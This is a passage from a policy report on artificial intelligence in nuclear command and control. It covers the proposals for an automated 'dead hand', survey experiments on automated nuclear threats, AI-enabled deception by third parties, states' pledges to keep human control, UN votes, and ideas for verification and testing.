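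Lowther and McGiffin consider three other solutions. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a surprise attack, for example by moving land-based missiles around on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles near its rivals so that they had equally little time to respond and might agree to arms control. They see serious drawbacks in all three, so they propose AI as a fourth option.

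Their later article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), explains how the system might work. Soon after taking office, the president would go through many attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would detect an attack and show the president the response chosen for the closest scenario. In a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy about the switch. The software would then match any incoming attack to the closest scenario and authorise the response by itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and a person would step in if they did not.

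Lowther and McGiffin say that this avoids giving AI authority to decide, since the president has decided in advance. But the software would still have to decide whether an attack was under way and which scenario it resembled. Perimeter waited for explosions, whereas their automatic mode would react to incoming weapons, which would in effect be launch on warning without a president to question the warning.

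Requiring several algorithms to agree would help little if they had all been trained on similar simulated attacks and so made the same mistakes. The rule that a person must settle disagreements also fits badly with the system's purpose of acting when people have no time to.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputes the need for an automatic retaliation system. Over long distances, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time, although they can't tell where it will land. Russia's underwater drone Poseidon can threaten ports but could hardly reach the American nuclear headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched near the coast are a real danger to Washington, but not a new one. Even if bombers and silos were destroyed, some American missile submarines would be safe at sea.

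O'Brien also doubts that software could cope with the data. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, but such a program always knows where every piece is. In a war, the enemy would feed false information to American sensors and destroy some of them. AI has become far more capable since 2019, so O'Brien's general doubts about its abilities are now much less convincing, but the objection about missing and false data still holds.

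There are simpler ways to ensure retaliation. O'Brien suggests more mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft, and letters of last resort, the sealed orders that British submarines carry in case an attack destroys the government. These all keep a person in charge. For a country with submarines that an enemy can't find, they seem to solve most of the problem a dead hand is meant to solve.

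The case for automatic retaliation might look stronger to a weaker state that fears losing both its leaders and its weapons. Ford thinks few governments would give up control of nuclear launches, but would "not put anything past" North Korea. Ford also sees some logic in full autonomy after an all-out nuclear war has begun, when the only aim left is to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons quickly.

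### Using automation to make threats believable

A dead hand is meant to deter an attack, but an aggressor could also use automation to make a nuclear threat more convincing. A threat against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Strategists often compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Giving a computer control over a nuclear launch could have a similar effect, because the computer would carry out the threat despite the consequences unless someone had programmed it not to.

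Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea on the British public and members of parliament (MPs). Past crises are a poor guide to whether nuclear threats work, partly because leaders choose when to make them. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) argue that the debate pays too little attention to this selection problem. An experiment can avoid it by assigning the type of threat at random.

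In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect such an attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that this system is on.

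Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 MPs in October 2024. Each member of the public saw one of the two threats, while each MP saw both in random order. All respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether Britain should cross it.

| Effect of automating the threat | First public survey | MPs |
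|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | No significant difference (39.1%, compared with 38.5%) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower: 20% strongly opposed it, compared with 10.9% | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance that Russia launches by mistake | About 13 points higher | No significant difference (28.2%, compared with 26.3%) |

In the second public survey, the wording no longer stressed that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was too small to rule out chance.

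The MPs were more willing to back down from an automated threat even though they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. The survey results fit either explanation. The effect is also small. Nine points is only about ten or eleven of the 117 MPs, and average opposition to crossing the line moved by 0.18 on a seven-point scale.

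These were answers to a questionnaire, and a real prime minister would also hear from allies, generals and intelligence agencies. The scenario also confirmed that the system was on, which removed one of the biggest doubts. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz accept that a real government would struggle to prove this, because it would not show its enemy the code. It might also bluff about having the system on, to gain the advantage without the danger. But they think an opponent who even suspects that the system exists could become more cautious.

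### Why a threat that works may be too dangerous

Automating a nuclear threat can make nuclear war far more likely, even if it makes the threat somewhat more effective. Suppose that an opponent defies a human-controlled threat 60 per cent of the time and an automated one 51 per cent of the time. If a human leader would carry out one in 20 of the defied threats, the human-controlled threat leads to nuclear use in 3 per cent of cases. A computer that always carried out its threat would use nuclear weapons in 51 per cent of cases. By automating the threat, the leader gives up the chance to back down, which usually keeps a failed nuclear threat from becoming a war.

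Even a threat that always succeeded would carry a risk of accidental war. If a nuclear war would harm the threatening state 1,000 times as much as the concession it sought would benefit it, raising the threat's chance of success by nine percentage points would justify an added risk of accidental war of at most about 1 in 11,000. Nobody could test a launch system enough to show it was that safe. In the Estonian scenario, the software would have to distinguish a NATO attack from a training flight or a faulty radar reading while a war was under way.

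The opponent might also automate its own threats. Neither side could then back down, like two drivers in a game of chicken who have both thrown away their steering wheels. Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch "incredibly dangerous" and advise NATO countries against it, but warn that others may be tempted. They recommend that nuclear-armed states protect their second-strike forces as the surest way to avoid being trapped by such a threat.

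### Could a third party start the war?

A third party can make a state fear attack by its rival. In a catalytic nuclear war, a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. During the Cold War, the main worry was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately draw the United States and the Soviet Union into such a war. This never happened, but Johnson (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that AI makes it more plausible.

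Johnson gives the example of a false news report in 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then said that the report was false. The case shows that a crude fake can reach a senior minister, but not that one could start a war, since neither side appears to have prepared to fight.

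AI could make such a deception more convincing. Someone might combine a fake video of a president ordering an attack with false messages from soldiers and a cyberattack on a warning radar. Johnson thinks that most non-state groups cannot break into warning systems today, but that AI will lower the skill required. Leaders with too much information and too little time are more likely to rely on quick, intuitive judgements. Rendall and colleagues also warn that advanced AI could help third parties spread deception during a crisis.

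Whether a fake succeeds depends partly on how close the two powers already are to war. Suppose leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance of attack, then receive a forged report that they consider twice as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, their estimate rises to 33 per cent. In the first-strike model, that is above the most exposed state's threshold of 30 per cent but well below the safest state's threshold of 75 per cent. To reach 75 per cent, the report would have to seem 12 times as likely if an attack were coming as if it were not.

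## Rules for keeping humans in control of nuclear use

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people should keep control over nuclear weapons. Some of their statements cover only the decision to use a weapon, while others also cover the work that leads up to the decision and the steps that carry it out.

### What each state has promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022, in a joint paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They committed to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" presumably includes judging whether a warning is real, and "executing" includes sending the order to the launch crews.

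Most of the table comes from the Arms Control Association's July 2026 fact sheet, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| State | Main statements | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint paper, 2022; national report, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions |
| Britain | Joint paper and defence AI strategy, 2022 | Informing and executing decisions; "human political control" at all times |
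| France | Joint paper, 2022, cited again in its 2026 national report | Informing and executing decisions |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, 2024; white paper, 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; human control of "all relevant weapons systems" |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement |
| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" |
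| Pakistan | Summit document, 2024; comment to the UN | Endorsed the broad wording of the 2022 paper; supports human control over decisions on use |
| Israel, North Korea | None | Nothing |

In November 2024, the Chinese and American presidents, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear ...". The statement is valuable because two rivals agreed on it, but it does not cover warning, planning or the sending of orders.

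In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, the US Congress stated that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The principle covers what happens after the president decides, but not the information behind the decision. The section is a statement of policy, so it sets no tests that a system must pass.

The American wording has changed slightly. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's national report of May 2026 promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for the same tasks, but drops "all actions". The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation, which is probably what the administration intended. A lawyer could still argue that the new text requires a person somewhere in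 each stage, not at every critical step.

Russia is a recent addition to the list. In October 2025, the SIPRI study *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) counted it with India, Israel and North Korea as states that had no clear official position. Russia said in its 2026 report that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its top leaders. This describes current practice but does not commit Russia to keeping it. The wording is also loose enough to fit Perimeter, which left the final launch to an officer in a bunker. In 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that replacing humans in the decision was "currently impractical", which leaves open what Russia might do when the technology improves.

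Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a detailed promise about them.

### A launch that most pledges would allow

Suppose one AI program combines a country's satellite and radar data. During a war, it mistakenly reports, with high confidence, that 40 missiles are on their way. An officer forwards the report without looking at the original sensor data because there is no time. The president, who has five minutes to decide, believes the report and orders a launch, and two crew members turn their keys.

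| Pledge | Would this launch comply? |
|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement | Yes, because a person made the decision |
| India's statement | Yes, for the same reason |
| Section 1638 | Yes, because people carried out the order |
| Russia's 2026 report | Probably, because people were involved and a leader decided |
| US report of 2026 | Unclear, because an officer forwarded the warning but did not check it |
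| Joint paper of 2022 | Arguably not, because nobody controlled an assessment that was critical to the decision |

Even the joint paper has a loophole, because the government could say that the officer was "involved" and there is no agreed definition to prove it wrong. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues more generally that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that they have to rely on them.

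### What diplomats mean by control

Diplomats have argued about human control since 2014, mostly in UN talks on autonomous conventional weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted people to keep significant control over selecting and attacking targets. A mistaken nuclear launch might meet that standard, since people would have chosen the targets in advance and ordered the attack.

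A 2024 UN report on the talks lists more demanding conditions. Operators need enough information about the weapon and the situation, and they must be able to use their judgement, change the mission and switch the system off. The president in the example had too little information to judge the warning. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so any intervention has to come before launch.

The governments disagree about such definitions. Russia opposes putting terms like "meaningful human control" into agreements because international law does not define them. Britain says the right degree of involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The United States requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" for conventional weapons, a lower standard than it sets for nuclear ones.

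According to Su and colleagues, officials from some states without nuclear weapons worried that a promise of human control over nuclear weapons might make it seem legitimate for humans to use them. The United States was seeking wide support for a 2023 declaration on military AI, so it left the promise out.

### The UN, the NPT and the summits

States without nuclear weapons have since pressed for firmer rules, and the nuclear-armed states have mostly resisted. In November 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States.

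The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but it is not legally binding.

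Of the nine nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan abstained and the other six voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from a Singaporean research school, gives their reasons. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan complained that the text covered too few of the risks. By voting against it, the three Western states rejected a demand close to what they had promised in 2022. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026.

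The United States has also become more hostile to UN work on military AI in general. It supported a broad resolution in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, which the committee approved by 166 votes to 5. The American delegation said the text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

That resolution led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) writes that many participants wanted humans to make any decision on nuclear use. But they could not agree on measures, and Russia firmly opposed binding ones. Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with a weak agreement that left open whether future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer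 robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The 2026 NPT Review Conference prompted the new national reports from the United States, Russia and France but did not bring a wider breakthrough. Hossain (2026), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife*, described non-proliferation efforts as stalled in June.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) once looked more promising. The 2024 summit in South Korea produced a "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the broad wording on informing and executing decisions, and the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the final declaration.

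Official US–China talks have not built on the Biden–Xi statement. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice. American and Chinese specialists met unofficially in Beijing that month, but they discussed the security of nuclear materials.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nine nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine had boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

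### Turning control into procedures

A government can make its own promise more specific without a treaty. It could start with a fail-safe review, in which independent experts periodically look for ways nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The United States began one in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold such reviews and to include AI in them. Reviewers would have to find out where AI is used, including in intelligence and cyber systems outside nuclear command, and trace how an error could reach the leader. They could no longer assume that every system behaves as its designers intended.

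The review could lead to different limits for different uses of AI. A government might allow AI for maintenance, require human checks where it helps with warning or planning, and forbid it from authorising a launch. In 2023, members of Congress proposed one such narrow limit, a ban on spending government money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. Su and colleagues also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. They think it might have to cover every autonomous vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise describe a nuclear drone as conventional. Russia would probably object, since the ban could cover its Poseidon drone.

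AI that meets these limits would still need testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a common American standard with three parts. Testers would measure how often a model invents facts, attack the system as an enemy would, and watch how operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure. The last test deals directly with automation bias. Testers could plant false assessments in drills and count how often officers accept them. To show that officers accept fewer than 1 in 100, testers would need about 300 independent drills without a failure. Running that many would take a lot of work, but it is much easier to collect data from drills than from real nuclear attacks.

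Independent sensor channels would help officers catch a false assessment. A rule could require at least one sensor's data to reach them without passing through the software that handles the others. In the example, an officer with a separate radar display might have seen that there was nothing on it. The rule would also have to assign someone to watch the display.

To give leaders time to decide, a government could set a minimum period between a warning of attack and any launch order. A ten-minute minimum would fit within a 30-minute warning. With a 15-minute warning, however, the president might have only five minutes to decide, so a ten-minute minimum would in effect forbid launch on warning. A state could accept this only if it was confident that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. A weaker rule would require that any time AI saves go to the leader's decision rather than to a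 faster launch.

### Agreements between rivals

Some measures need a rival's cooperation. Moscow and Washington set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed on a link for cyber incidents in 2013. Su and colleagues suggest similar links for AI, especially between India and Pakistan. If an Indian drone crossed the border because of a software fault, for example, India could report this before Pakistan had to guess the drone's purpose. Leaders could also use the link to ask about a suspicious video, since AI-generated fakes spread during the two countries' conflict in May 2025. Either side could lie over a hotline, so it works better if both have used it honestly in calmer times.

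States could also notify each other of exercises and agree on rules for close encounters. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for ships and aircraft in 1972, and extended it to other dangerous military activities in 1989. Su and colleagues think such agreements could be a model for AI, because restricting what forces do may be easier than banning a technology.

The most ambitious rule of this kind would restrain states from threatening each other's nuclear command or second-strike forces. They might promise to stay out of each other's warning networks, leave warning satellites alone and stop rehearsing hunts for missile submarines. This would reduce the pressure to strike first, even if neither side changed its own software.

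The rule would be hard to apply in a war. In 2024 and 2025, Ukraine used AI-guided drones on a large scale, and some damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. Russia has used those bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities, so Ukraine would reasonably refuse to treat them as off limits. Russia could still see the attacks as a threat to its nuclear forces.

### Checking software inside secret systems

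Software is harder to inspect than missiles, which can be counted. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, Russian and American inspectors could visit each other's bases and compare what they saw with the numbers each side had declared. Software has no visible size or number, and a state could remove a forbidden program before a visit and reinstall it minutes after it ended. A state would also never let a rival read the code of its nuclear command system, because the rival could look for flaws to attack.

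Random visits are more likely to find forbidden equipment spread across many sites than a forbidden program, which might need only one computer in a headquarters that no foreigner may enter. For example, if a state had secretly fitted forbidden equipment at 10 of 200 launch sites, inspectors who visited 20 sites at random would have about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10.

Inspectors could check some physical signs instead:

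- Whether bombers and other nuclear-armed vehicles have crews.
- Whether a missile can launch without someone turning a key or connecting a cable by hand.
- Whether a state stores its warheads apart from its missiles, which would make a fully automatic launch impossible.

States could also publish their rules and test standards, and invite observers to a launch drill. A drill would show that people can carry out each step, but it wouldn't rule out software doing the same. A physical gap between the warning computers and the launch equipment would be better evidence that software can't launch weapons, if inspectors could examine enough of the wiring.

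These checks all concern how a decision to use nuclear weapons is carried out. They would not show whether an intelligence agency had used a language model to write a report for the president, so the promise about "informing" decisions is the most useful and the hardest to verify.

### Objections to pledges and limits

Critics say that the pledges are easy to make. Su and colleagues cite specialists who call them "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules to support them. Few leaders want to hand a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so they give up little by promising not to. For the same reason, they will probably keep the promise. A written pledge also gives officials something to cite when they object to a new system. The Arms Control Association regards the pledges as meaningful first steps, which is compatible with the view of its director, Daryl Kimball,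 in *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) that the human-in-the-loop principle is "woefully insufficient".

The United States, Britain and France raised the concern at the UN that limits could block useful improvements. A ban on all AI in early warning would also ban software that detects faulty sensors. A government could instead allow AI to be used to identify possible false alarms, but never to confirm an attack. The software might then wrongly suggest that a real attack is a false alarm, which could delay the response. A state with submarines safely at sea could accept that risk more easily than one that relies on launch on warning.

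Rivals may also cheat, but this matters more for some rules than for others. A rival that secretly automated its launches might save the five minutes its leader would have spent deciding. This would increase the danger of accidental war for everyone, but a state whose submarines could still retaliate would gain nothing by automating its own launches in response. It can keep people in control whatever its rival does. A state that broke limits on hunting submarines or entering command networks, however, could gain the ability to disarm its opponent, so states are unlikely to accept strict limits on these activities without some way to detect violations.
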